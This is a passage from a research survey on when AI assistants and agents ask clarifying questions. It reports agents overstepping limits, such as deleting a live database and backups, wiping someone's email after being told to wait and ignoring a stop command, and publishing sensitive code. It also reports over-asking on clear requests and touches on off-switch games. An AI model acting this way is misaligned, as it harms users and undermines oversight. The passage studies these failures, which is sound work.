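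Models learned less about when to ask. A version of Llama 2 that could choose whether to ask for clarification did so for about 56% of the questions and scored 24.3. It would have scored 23.4 if the same share had been picked at random. Its choices matched human judgements of ambiguity 53.7% of the time, barely more than the 52.1% expected by chance. It was better at recognizing clear questions that it could answer correctly without help.

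### Rewarding the final answer or the whole conversation

STaR-GATE, the method that Andukuri and colleagues developed, is for requests where the best answer depends on the person, such as a request for a pasta recipe. Its training data pairs everyday requests with invented people, each with a written profile. GPT-4 reads the profile and writes an ideal answer for that person. The model being trained sees only the request, and can ask up to three questions of a simulator that knows the profile. Each conversation receives the score

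ln P(ideal answer | request, conversation)

where P is the probability that the original model gives to the ideal answer. If the person is vegetarian, a question that brings this out makes a vegetarian recipe more probable and so earns a higher score. The method generates ten conversations for each pair, keeps the best one, and trains the model to imitate its questions.

After two rounds of training, the model gave final answers that GPT-4 preferred to the original model's on 72% of tasks. Better questions may account for only a small part of this improvement, and much of it seems to have come from learning to use what the person said. When the original model wrote the final answers from the trained model's conversations, those answers won only 57% of the time after two rounds of training and 50% after three.

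Other versions of the training failed. A model trained only on questions lost the ability to answer and kept asking. Another, trained to imitate ideal answers that GPT-4 wrote using the full profile, began inventing details about people that they had never mentioned.

CollabLLM rewards a reply for its effect on the rest of the conversation. From each possible reply, a simulator and the model play out the next few turns, and the reply earns the average of

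task success − length penalty + interactivity score

The length penalty is at most 1. A language model assigns the interactivity score, from 0 to 1, based on how well the assistant engages the user. In the word-splitting example, asking first earned a much higher reward because the simulated conversations continued long enough for the answers to improve the code.

Wu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model this way and compared it with the same model prompted to ask questions. They report an average relative gain of 18.5% in task performance, but from low starting scores. For example, the best version for each task raised the share of hard mathematics problems solved from 12.5% to 16.5%, and the share of programs that passed their tests from 11% to 14%.

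The user study is stronger evidence. Each of 201 people wrote a document with one of three assistants over at least eight turns. Compared with the original model, CollabLLM increased satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time people spent by 10.4%. It was also faster than the prompted model, which people criticized for repeating questions. One person similarly complained that CollabLLM had asked them to repeat information.

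CollabLLM also learned to ask for clarification when none was needed. On a separate test, it asked for clarification on about 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16% for the original model, but also on about 28% of clear ones, up from 10%.

### Separate rewards for when and what to ask

A single reward for the final result doesn't distinguish between asking at the wrong time and asking the wrong thing. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) propose CIGAsk, a method that adds one reward for when the model asks and another for what it asks. The training data consists of questions labeled as ambiguous or unambiguous, each with a known right answer.

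The reward for what to ask is called counterfactual information gain:

IG = ln P(right answer | conversation with the user's reply) − ln P(right answer | same conversation without the reply)

A frozen copy of the model, which doesn't change during training, supplies both probabilities. In one example, a user asks for a company's operating loss carryforward, and the table lists figures for 2018 and 2019. Suppose the frozen copy gives the right figure a probability of 20%. If the model being trained asks which year the user means, the reply might raise this to 80%, a gain of ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. If it asks for "more context" and the user just repeats the request, the probability might rise only to 22%, a gain of 0.10. The method limits the gain to between −0.5 and 2, then multiplies it by 0.3.

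The reward for when to ask depends on the label:

| | Model asks | Model doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous question | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear question | −0.3 | 0 |

The model also earns up to 1 for the quality of its final answer. Li and colleagues tested the parts separately on questions about financial reports, using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

| Rewards used with the final-answer reward | Answer score (out of 1) | Asked about ambiguous questions | Asked about clear questions |
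|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |
| Information gain only | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Reward for when to ask only | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| Neither | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |

With only the final-answer reward, the model rarely asked questions. The reward for when to ask made it ask far more often, and information gain made the answers that followed more accurate. The answer score fell to 0.607 when the model being trained, rather than a frozen copy, supplied the probabilities.

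The model asked for clarification on 26% of clear questions, and only 16% of the questions in the dataset are ambiguous. If the test had the same mix, about three in five of the model's clarifying questions were unnecessary. The same training produced a much better balance in a Gemma model, which asked for clarification on 81.3% of ambiguous questions and 3.1% of clear ones.

Unlike Deng and colleagues' method, CIGAsk would give little credit for a detail that doesn't help with the answer, such as the colour of the only shirt in an order. But its training requires the right answer, which is harder to supply for an essay or a tidy folder than for a figure in a table.

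### Questions that matter and that people can answer

A software bug report can omit several details, and the person who wrote it may not know all the missing details. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied which questions help when a report is incomplete. They had GPT-5 rewrite real reports to leave out some information, then gave the rewritten reports to a coding agent. The agent's success rate was 23.7% across 700 rewritten reports, compared with 43.8% with the full reports.

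Details of the error, such as the message the program printed, predicted success best, ahead of guidance on how to write the fix. The exact ranking is uncertain because the estimates overlap. The researchers also compared questions that a simulated user could answer from the full report with questions it couldn't. People can usually share an error message or a version number, but few could answer "What is the internal state of the cache manager?"

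They used these findings to train CLARITI, an 8-billion-parameter model that asks questions on the coding agent's behalf. Its reward is the average of four numbers:

- the share of its questions that the report doesn't already answer
- the share that are specific to this report and don't repeat each other
- the share that the user can answer
- the average importance of the information requested, based on how well each kind predicted success

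The model must do well enough on each measure before the next one counts. Otherwise it could score well on answerability by asking for information the user had already given.

The table gives the results on 250 reports. The coding agent was the same throughout.

| Who asked the questions | Questions per report | Share the user could answer | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | – | 22.4% |
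| GPT-5 nano | 5.2 | 34% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 37% | 35.6% |
| CLARITI, trained without the reward for answerability | 2.5 | 34% | 24.4% |
| CLARITI, trained without the reward for importance | 2.2 | 39% | 32.0% |
| CLARITI | 3.0 | 37% | 36.8% |
| Nobody, but with the full report | 0 | – | 41.6% |

CLARITI led GPT-5 by only three bugs, so the two performed about equally well, but CLARITI asked 41% fewer questions. Going by the averages, it received only about one usable answer per report, while GPT-5 received nearly two. CLARITI made up for this by asking about more useful things. About 26% of its questions concerned the error, compared with 10% of GPT-5's. For a bug that added stray spaces to a PDF, CLARITI asked for screenshots, a short example and version numbers. To answer one of GPT-5's questions, the user would have had to inspect the typesetting code and work out where the spaces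 came from.

Removing the reward for answerability cut the success rate by 12 points. Vijayvargiya and colleagues suggest that unanswerable questions clutter the material the coding agent has to read. But the share of answerable questions fell by only three points, so other differences between the two training runs may have contributed.

Asking more questions doesn't make up for asking ones that people can't answer or whose answers wouldn't change what the system does. In the folder example, a full answer was worth 4.8. If the person has only a one-in-three chance of being able to answer, the question is worth 1.6 on average but still takes their time.

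### Learning preferences before there is a task

A system can also ask about someone's preferences before they request anything. In 2023, Li, Tamkin and colleagues proposed a method for this called generative active task elicitation (GATE). A language model asks the person open questions and uses the transcript to guide its later decisions. According to Andukuri and colleagues, in areas such as content recommendation, GATE took people less effort than writing their own instructions and worked as well or better.

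CLIPR, described in *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026), turns a conversation with the user into written rules. It starts with about ten typical situations in which several actions would be acceptable, such as choosing a drink to go with a sandwich. The model looks for features that distinguish the options, such as temperature or sweetness, and asks about those the user hasn't covered. After at most ten questions, it writes rules such as "Always prioritize healthy food options". An adaptive version asks for more feedback when its accuracy drops unusually far, and adopts new rules only if they do at least as well as the old ones on earlier cases.

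CLIPR chose the preferred action in 82.6% of kitchen tasks, averaged over five language models, compared with 62.3% for GATE. Showing the models ten examples with the right choices marked worked almost as well, at 82.4%. But in a test where a robot fetched objects for someone who ranked Coke above Pepsi and Pepsi above Sprite, accuracy was only 28.2% with the examples, compared with 66.3% for CLIPR. A person can state a ranking like this in one sentence, while a few example choices are consistent with many rankings.

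In a study with 30 people, the adaptive version was right 84.0% of the time on familiar kinds of task, compared with 69.5% for GATE. On new kinds of task, it was right 87.3% of the time and GATE 85.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. Some of the adaptive version's lead on familiar tasks may come from extra feedback that GATE didn't receive.

Written rules have the advantage that people can read and correct them. In the folder example, a system with a rule such as "keep a copy of anything that isn't a temporary file" wouldn't need to ask about archiving. But the rule may not suit files that arrive later, like the earlier rule written for a folder of program logs. CLIPR assumes preferences are fairly stable, and the user study held each person's preferences fixed to make the comparison fair.

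### The simulated user

Training takes thousands of conversations, so most of these methods rely on a simulated user, which usually has a fixed intention and keeps answering however many questions it gets.

A simulator can also misstate the intention it was given. When Li and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with a 3-billion-parameter simulator, CIGAsk's answer score fell from 0.795 to 0.677. In eight cases they checked by hand, the small simulator replied correctly only once. For example, when asked which expense it meant, it named research and development instead of administrative costs. A 7-billion-parameter simulator replied correctly in all eight cases, and training with it worked nearly as well as training with GPT-4o.

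A simulator that gets its facts right may still behave unlike a person. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators on the same 165 customer service tasks, carried out with an AI agent. The simulators were more cooperative, gave more information at the start and showed less real uncertainty. When the agent made a mistake, they tended to change course quietly instead of objecting. The agent therefore succeeded more often with simulators than with people. Simulators also rated the agent too generously.

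On a 0-to-100 scale of resemblance to real users, the best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. The study may understate the difference in ordinary use, because the people were also acting out assigned goals and didn't have to work out what they wanted.

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested whether this lack of realism affects the assistants that developers train. They trained copies of the same small model, changing only the simulator. One simulator was a language model told to play a user. Another was trained on real people's messages to chatbots, which are often vague or incomplete.

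In a study with 283 people, the assistant trained with the role-playing simulator won 51% of comparisons with the untrained assistant, no better than chance. The one trained with the more realistic simulator won 58%. Using a larger model improved the simulator trained on real messages but not the role-playing one.

With the role-playing simulator, the two assistants scored almost the same, 88.5 and 88.7 out of 100. With the realistic simulator, the assistant trained on role-play scored 72.9 and the other scored 82.5. A developer who tests an assistant only with the simulator used to train it would miss this difference.

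These were general writing conversations, so they don't directly measure the quality of clarifying questions. CollabLLM also shows that training with a role-playing simulator can help real users. A simulator trained on real messages may not be realistic in every setting. UserLM-8B, an earlier simulator also trained on chatbot users' messages, scored only 62.0 in the customer service study. It had learned how people chat, which may not have prepared it to pursue an assigned goal such as a refund or flight change.

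Developers can also make simulated users difficult. *A Tri-Agent Framework for Evaluating and Aligning Question Clarification Capabilities* (Zhao, Pandey and Misra, 2025) describes a test in which the simulated user can give vague or irrelevant replies. CIGAsk's simulated user is instructed to answer only what the model asks and to push back on vague questions. Such instructions cover the difficulties developers have thought of, but real users may cause others.

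### When users don't yet know what they want

Most simulated users have a complete intention that they haven't stated. *DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) considers people who are still forming one. In its example, someone asks for a personal essay and finds the draft too formal. The assistant asks what tone they want, but they don't know. They find a second draft too emotional and a third too distant. After several more turns, they realize that they want something revealing but restrained.

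Their simulator represents the user's intentions as a tree, with general aims at the top and more specific ones below. A user might start out knowing only that a poem should include an animal. Below that is a pet, and below that a cat. The simulated user can't ask for a cat until the assistant has helped them discover that they want one, either by suggesting it or by showing a draft that includes one. Several near misses can also lead them there. Each reply earns

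number of newly discovered intentions − length penalty

with the penalty again at most 1. A broad question such as "What kind of animal?" earns nothing if the user hasn't got that far, while a choice between a pet and a wild animal may help.

Models trained this way uncovered about 10% more of the simulated users' intentions than the best alternative, in conversations about a third shorter. CollabLLM did worse because it mostly asked questions these users couldn't answer, and one Llama model did worse for the same reason after being told to help users discover what they wanted. These results partly follow from the simulator's design, which makes broad questions fail. A study in which 75 people did writing tasks provides more independent evidence. They were more satisfied with the trained model and finished sooner when using it.

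Kim and colleagues' simulated users never drop an intention once they discover it, and the assistant can only reveal wishes that were already in the tree. Real people may drop an idea after seeing it. An assistant that offers only a choice between deleting and archiving old files could also steer someone towards an archive they would never have thought of and don't need. Showing them the files' names and sizes first would help them decide without suggesting an answer.

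## How agents act when a task is underspecified

An agent may take dozens or hundreds of actions before the user sees a result. A user can correct a chatbot that misreads the question about Annie by sending another message, but an agent that misreads "old files" may delete some of them, rewrite the scripts that used them and change the project's documentation to match. A user who notices only at the end has to find and undo every step that depended on the wrong guess.

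Longer tasks also require more guesses. If each guess is independent and has a 95% chance of being right, an agent will fill ten gaps without a mistake about 60% of the time, and 20 gaps about 36% of the time. Real guesses are not independent, and some mistakes are harmless, but an error rate that is acceptable for a single answer may be too high for a long task.

Asking also has greater drawbacks. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a test of agents on long tasks, notes that the person has to switch attention, the work waits for a reply, and too many questions wear down the person's trust. The rule for when a question is worth asking still applies, but both asking and not asking can do more harm.

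*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident at the company PocketOS. An agent was reportedly working on a task meant for the staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing, when it deleted the live database and its backups. The deletion disrupted the car-rental businesses that relied on them.

### Leaving out the goal, the context or the limits

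Agents fail in different ways depending on which part of a task is unclear or missing. *AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adapted 48 tasks, such as setting folder permissions and writing a sales report, from two existing tests and used seven versions of each. One version gave the agent everything it needed. The other six made the goal, the context or the constraints either ambiguous or missing. Context means what the agent needs to find and use the right inputs, and constraints are limits on what it may do.

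In the full version of one task, the agent must count the lines in a file. In the version with an ambiguous goal, it must provide "a suitable summary" of the file. In the version with no goal, it learns only where the file is and what it must not open.

The researchers tested two DeepSeek V4 models, two GPT-5.6 models and GLM-5.3. Each model ran in four harnesses, the programs that give a model tools and manage the information it receives. The researchers ran every combination three times, for a total of 20,160 runs. They counted a run as successful if the agent completed the task and respected the constraints, always judging by the full version.

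| Version | Completed the task | Respected the constraints | Did both | Asked a question | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full information | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – | 107,000 |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 13.2% | 127,000 |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% | 120,000 |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 11.7% | 181,000 |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% | 166,000 |
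| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 5.8% | 126,000 |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% | 138,000 |

When given no goal, most agents broke no rules but didn't finish the task. This wasn't always a fault, because nobody replied to the agents' questions, and an agent that sensibly asked what to do and waited still counted as unsuccessful. But many agents stopped without asking. In a closer analysis of GLM-5.3 in the Codex harness, 112 of the runs with no goal ended unfinished with no rule broken. The agent had asked a question in 55 of them and asked none in the other 57.

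When context was unclear, agents mostly wasted effort. They used up to 69% more tokens than with full information, probably because they were finding and comparing possible sources, and they still succeeded far less often.

Unclear constraints are the hardest for a user to notice because the agent still completes the task. When the constraints were missing, agents completed slightly more tasks than with full information, but they broke a constraint in every completed run.

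Huang and colleagues also estimated how much answers to the agents' questions would have helped. Whenever an agent asked a question, they replaced that run's result with the same agent's average on the full version. Success with the goal missing rose from 12.5% to 36.6%, overtaking success with an ambiguous goal, which rose to 31.6%, apparently because an agent with no goal is more likely to notice the problem and ask. With the constraints missing, success rose only to 3.2%, because agents rarely asked. These estimates are on the high side, since the method assumes a complete answer and ignores any rule the agent broke before asking.

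How often agents asked depended heavily on the harness. Across the six incomplete versions, agents asked in 8.5–10.7% of runs in three of the harnesses and in 26.6% in the fourth, NullClaw. The larger DeepSeek model asked in 47.3% of runs in NullClaw and 3.0% in OpenClaw, while GPT-5.6 Sol asked less often in NullClaw (10.5%) than in OpenClaw (19.4%). A developer therefore can't assume that a model that asks good questions in one product will do so in another.

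An agent's results with full information were also a poor guide to its results without it. The two GPT-5.6 models had the highest success rates on the full versions and the lowest on the incomplete ones, and giving them credit for their questions didn't change that order. A single success also didn't mean the agent had understood the task. The smaller DeepSeek model did best on the incomplete versions, succeeding at least once in three attempts 39.9% of the time, but it succeeded in all three only 11.0% of the time.

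### Rules that nobody stated

The objection that no agent can obey a rule it was never told is largely right for the versions with missing constraints. In a scheduling task, the full version bans access to protected material, and a tool's description warns that the tool exposes credentials and isn't needed. The version with missing constraints drops the ban, describes the same tool as a way to "get the complete validation packet for this task", and invites the agent to use any validation material that looks useful. An agent that opened the packet was doing what the request suggested, so the 0% success rate is weak evidence of bad judgement.

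The versions with ambiguous constraints are a fairer test. In the scheduling task, the ambiguous version still tells the agent not to retrieve clearly secret material. But it describes the packet as something used to complete the submission, so the agent may learn that the packet contains credentials only after opening it. Agents respected the constraints in 46.6% of such runs.

Some of the remaining violations were avoidable. In a task about website access logs, the larger DeepSeek model in the Codex harness broke the constraints in all three runs of the ambiguous version, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke none in six runs across two harnesses. The DeepSeek model didn't need to open the secret material, since its report was byte-for-byte identical whether or not it did. A user who checked only the report would have seen nothing wrong.

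In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) gave the coding agent Claude Code pairs of harmless tasks that differed only in whether the prompt stated what the agent was allowed to do. The agent overstepped in 0.0% of the tasks with the statement and 17.1% of those without it. Even when the limits were unstated, then, it stayed within them about five times out of six.

The example that motivates their test resembles the project folder example. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), a blog article on this research, Claude Code deleted every file it found during a clean-up job, including the only copy of a live system's credentials.

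People rely on unstated limits all the time. Someone who hires a plumber doesn't expect to have to tell them not to read the post on the kitchen table. An agent can infer limits of this kind, such as not deleting the only copy of something, but it can't infer arbitrary ones, such as a company rule against using last year's figures, unless the user states them or the agent asks. Huang and colleagues advise users who are short of time to state the limits first, because agents seldom ask about them.

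### Research that answers a different question

When an agent writes a report instead of changing files, a wrong guess may leave no visible damage. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, studied agents that search the literature and write long answers with citations. They first collected two weeks of queries from three junior researchers, who rewrote a query whenever the answer wasn't what they needed. In 176 of 203 pairs, the final query contained information that the first one lacked:

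- 45% of the 176 first queries lacked a limit on scope, such as a period, place or population.
- 37% lacked a precise technical term.
- 33% lacked a preference about the answer, such as which things to compare.

These figures describe queries that had already failed, from only three people, so they don't show how often queries in general leave something out.

The researchers then removed the same three kinds of information (scope, technical terms and preferences) from questions in three existing tests. Three agents answered both versions, and a language model graded every answer by what the full question required. When all three kinds were missing, scores fell by 26% to 65%, depending on the agent and the test. Removing only the scope or the technical terms usually lowered scores too, while removing only preferences had less effect.

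The answers still looked well supported. The share of cited documents that supported the claims went from 70.9% to 68.8% for GPT-5.4 and from 50.5% to 50.9% for the smaller DR Tulu. Neither change was statistically significant. One question asked about using an inhaled drug to treat bleeding after a tonsil operation. Without the mention of the operation, DR Tulu wrote mainly about bleeding in the lungs, and its score halved. Checking the citations would not have shown a reader that the answer was about the wrong patients.

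Some omissions did no harm. DR Tulu got full marks on a question about a skin disease even after the researchers removed the words "moderate-to-severe", because it discussed severe cases anyway.

The agents seldom asked for the missing information. When all of that information was removed, GPT-5.4 asked for clarification in 13–18% of cases, depending on the test, and the other two agents did so in 2% or fewer. Most answers showed no sign that the agent had noticed a gap. The agents also drew their search terms less from the user's question and more from outside both the question and the documents they had found. They were probably filling the gap with whatever their training made most familiar.

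When an agent did notice a gap, it usually stated an assumption and continued. In three of the four conditions, these answers lost more quality than those where the agent noticed nothing. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may notice mainly the serious gaps, while the ones they miss are often mild enough to guess. The result therefore doesn't show that stating assumptions makes answers worse. Testing that would require giving agents the same incomplete question with and without an instruction to state assumptions. The grading also gave no credit for showing the reader that the agent had answered a different question, which is the main reason to state an assumption.

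### Giving agents a way to ask

Nobody answered the agents' questions in either of these studies, but in LHAW, Pu and colleagues gave agents a tool for asking a simulated user who knew the missing information. They made 285 incomplete versions of tasks from three existing tests by removing one or two pieces of information from each. The tests cover online tool use, simulated office work and software repair.

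The researchers sorted these versions by running agents on them instead of judging the wording. A gap was critical if agents always failed without the missing information, "divergent" if their results varied, and harmless if they reliably worked out the answer. The researchers also removed versions that had become a different valid task. For example, "Find all users aged 18 to 34" without the ages is a clear request for all users.

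The table shows how often an agent succeeded at least once in three attempts.

| Test and model | Full instructions | Information removed | Removed, but able to ask | Runs with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online tools: Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% |
| Online tools: Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% |
| Online tools: GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% |
| Office work: Claude Opus 4.5 | 62% | 32% | 39% | 48% |
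| Office work: GPT-5.2 | 62% | 34% | 40% | 87% |
| Software repair: Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96% | 79% | 79% | 11% |
| Software repair: GPT-5.2 | 88% | 69% | 91% | 81% |

Being able to ask the user questions helped a great deal with online tools, less with office work, and in software repair only if the model did ask. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 both gained 32 points with online tools, but GPT-5.2 asked in more runs and asked more questions in each. Another language model judged that GPT-5.2 asked for more than it needed in 38% of the runs in which it asked anything. The simulated user was better informed and more patient than most real users, so these gains are probably near the upper limit for these models, which are now about a year old.

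The way an instruction was worded affected whether agents noticed that something was missing. Pu and colleagues found that replacing a detail with something vague, such as "the file", could be worse than deleting it, because agents then made confident wrong assumptions. Similarly, agents in AM-Bench asked more than twice as often when the goal was missing as when it was ambiguous. The vague wording in "Clear out the old files" is more dangerous than an omission because the instruction seems complete.

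Agents also responded to hints about how much of a burden a question would be. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 different descriptions of the user and had it attempt 100 tasks three times each. The last column shows how much the average share of checks the model passed per task rose when it could ask questions.

| What the agent knew about the user | Questions asked | Gain from asking |
|---|---|---|
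| Very busy, and not to be disturbed over minor details | 124 | 16.7 points |
| Nothing | 186 | 23.3 points |
| Working on other things but available | 241 | 23.8 points |
| Sitting with the agent, waiting to answer | 266 | 25.6 points |

The first extra questions helped most. Going from 124 to 186 questions added 6.6 points, while going from 186 to 266 added only 2.3. The agent also showed some ability to tell which gaps mattered. It asked about once per run when the gap was critical and the user was waiting, but only 0.22 times when the gap was harmless and the user was busy. A developer could therefore reduce unnecessary questions just by telling the agent how available the user is, though in this test the agent told not to disturb the user also failed to ask some necessary questions.

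### When Claude Code stops to ask

Data from real use shows different behavior, partly because users are there to reply. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined interactive sessions with Claude Code from late 2025 and early 2026. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it.

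Anthropic also had Claude sort the reasons for stopping in a sample of 500,000 completed turns. The most common were:

- offering a choice between approaches (35%)
- gathering diagnostic information or test results (21%)
- clarifying a vague or incomplete request (13%)
- requesting missing passwords or access (12%)
- getting approval before acting (11%)

Only 13% of the stops were explicitly about an unclear request. Some of the stops where Claude offered a choice between approaches may also have clarified the request, since a person who chooses between archiving and deleting reveals what they meant. Others probably concerned technical decisions that the person had no view on until Claude raised them.

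When people interrupted Claude, it was most often to give it missing technical context or correct it (32% of interruptions). Experienced users were more likely than new users to let Claude act without approving each step, but they also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They seem to have moved from checking every action in advance to watching and stepping in.

Anthropic cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features, such as a mode for planning before acting, may affect how often it asks. Claude did the classifying, and privacy rules kept the researchers from checking it against the conversations. The data covers one company's coding product, and the rate of questions doesn't show how often Claude should have asked but didn't. Finding those cases would require knowing what the users wanted. Tests like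 AM-Bench include that information because their designers wrote the full version of each task first.

### Acting on the wrong target

Ji and colleagues tested agents on jobs where a wrong guess can be destructive, such as deleting old branches of a code project or rolling back a release. Their test, UnderSpecBench, has 69 tasks with 32 wordings each. The wordings vary in how clearly they state the action, how precisely they identify the target, and whether a mistake would stay contained or spread to a shared or live system. The files, the tools and the right action are the same for every wording of a task, so differences in behaviour come from the wording.

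Across five combinations of model and harness, the agents acted on the wrong thing or did more than necessary in 27–46% of all runs, and in 56–68% of the runs in which they acted.

How clearly the instruction identified the target had the largest effect on what the agents did. When the instruction named the target exactly, 68% of actions were correct and went no further than necessary. When it used a phrase that fitted several things, such as "the old one", only 9% of actions met that standard, and 75% hit a wrong target. The agents still acted in 60% of these runs, compared with 71% when the target was named exactly. They could usually have listed the candidates and asked which one the user meant.

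The agents acted almost as often when a mistake would spread (64.0% of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5%). An agent that weighed the possible damage would have been much more cautious when a mistake would spread. Ji and colleagues suggest that a vague target makes agents ask because it leaves an obvious question, while danger alone doesn't point to any missing fact.

Models differed widely in how often they asked. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in 38% of runs in one harness and 45% in another, while DeepSeek V4 asked in 1.7%. The harness also mattered, as in AM-Bench. One small OpenAI model asked in 32% of runs in OpenAI's harness but only 11% in another, where it more often stopped after describing what it would do. The researchers suspect that OpenAI's harness makes asking easier by offering it as a tool.

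These results come from small or older models that worked without human approval on tasks with a single accepted answer. Products often require approval for risky actions, which would catch some of the mistakes but not all. Ji and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that Claude Code users approve 93% of the requests they see.

### Going beyond what the user allowed

An agent can also understand the task and still do something the user hadn't authorized. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected 44 real cases of this and developed them into 286 test tasks. In one, the user lets the agent consult a programming forum about an error. The agent posts a reply from the user's account, publishing sensitive code, and then reports the right fix.

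The researchers ran four models at two levels of reasoning effort in three harnesses, for 6,864 runs in total. Agents overstepped in 19.2% of them. The rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM-5.3, both at high effort in the same harness. Because they built the tasks around situations where agents had gone wrong before, the rate in everyday use could be much lower.

Overall, agents overstepped their authority at almost the same rate at low reasoning effort (19.3%) as at high effort (19.1%). SmarterArticles reports that Sol overstepped less at high effort in all three harnesses, while Claude Sonnet 5 overstepped more in all three. Agents that completed more tasks were no better or worse at staying within their authority.

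In matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped 23.5% of the time under ordinary pressures, compared with 17.6% when someone had planted malicious instructions. Ordinary pressures include a vague brief or a tempting problem next to the one the user mentioned. Agents also overstepped at similar rates whether or not the action would cause direct harm. A test that checks only for damage would therefore miss many cases, such as an agent archiving the right emails when the user had asked only for suggestions.

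Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that didn't. In this test, a simulated user refused any proposal that went too far, so asking could prevent a mistake. But the agents chose when to ask, and they may have done so on easier tasks or when they were already being careful. Making every agent ask might therefore reduce overstepping by less than the 7.6-point difference between the two groups.

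### Instructions that were clear

Better inference doesn't help when the instruction was already clear. In February 2026, according to SmarterArticles, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked the OpenClaw agent to look through her email and suggest what to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to". The same arrangement had worked for weeks on a test inbox, but her real inbox was much larger. The agent apparently lost the instruction when it compressed the emails to fit its working memory, and it began deleting them. She used her phone to tell it to stop, but it carried on, and she had to run to her computer.

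Yue later asked if it could recall her rule about waiting for permission, and the agent replied that it could and that it had broken the rule. This is weak evidence that it remembered the rule when it acted, because her question repeated the rule and the agent could have agreed either way.

From the outside, the same deletion can have several causes, each with a different remedy.

| What the agent had | Why it deleted the file | What could prevent it |
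|---|---|---|
| An instruction with several meanings | It chose the wrong one | A question, or more evidence about the user |
| An instruction that didn't mention the limit | It failed to infer the limit | Stating the limit, or asking before risky actions |
| A clear limit that it had since lost | Nothing told it to hold back | Keeping limits in the agent's view, or software that blocks deletion |
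| A clear limit that it could still see | It went ahead anyway | Different training, or software that blocks deletion |

A developer could tell the last two causes apart by repeating the task and restating the limit just before the agent acts. If the agent now stays within the limit, it had probably lost the instruction the first time.

The 19.2% figure combines several of these causes, because the tasks include both vague and clear instructions. Other results suggest that agents seldom disregard a clear limit they have just read. With full information, agents respected the constraints in 98.7% of AM-Bench runs, and Claude Code never overstepped in Qu and colleagues' paired tasks when the prompt stated what was allowed. But AM-Bench stopped every run after five minutes, which leaves little time for an agent to lose an instruction. Yue's agent followed her instruction for weeks but stopped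 following it when it had a full inbox to read.

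## Deferring to the person's correction

Summer Yue told her agent to stop, but it kept deleting her email. Software that blocks deletion would have protected her inbox, but a much more capable system might bypass it if doing so helped it finish its task. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Russell and others have therefore looked for conditions under which a system would accept being stopped because stopping serves its own goal.

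### One reward, known to one player

Their main tool is the assistance game, the kind of model that REVOIR applies to conversations. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out the version that most later work builds on. The person knows θ, a set of numbers that determines the reward, such as how much an archive is worth to them. The machine has only a belief about θ. Both act, turn after turn, and both receive the same reward:

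R(situation, person's action, machine's action; θ)

The machine's reward depends on what the person wants, not on how they rate the result, so a good rating for bad work does not increase that reward.

In an assistance game, the machine is still uncertain about the reward function when it acts, so its best action may be to ask a question or take a step it can undo. A simpler design, in which the machine first learns a reward function and then maximizes it, would treat the estimate as fact even where the machine had learned very little.

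Learning the reward from behaviour also assumes that the person behaves as if nobody were watching. But someone teaching another person to make coffee would teach better by slowing down and showing where the spare beans are than by making the coffee efficiently.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example with office supplies. A person makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, while a robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to the person and a staple 0.51. A person working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. The robot would then make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, they lose 0.02 on their own items, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

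In simulations of a robot learning to navigate, with 500 randomly chosen sets of reward parameters, the robot did better after demonstrations designed to teach than after expert demonstrations. The teaching demonstrations worked best when the robot expected the person to be fairly reliable but not perfect.

A machine's uncertainty about the reward affects its behaviour only while it can still learn something. Once the person has left and no more evidence will arrive, its best plan is to maximize the average of the rewards it considers possible, which is exactly what it would do if it were certain that this average was the true reward.

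### What an off switch is worth

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, reduce the assistance game to a single decision. A machine is considering an action worth *u* to the person. The person knows *u*, while the machine knows only how likely each value is. It has three options:

| The machine... | What happens | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| acts at once | The action goes ahead | E[u] |
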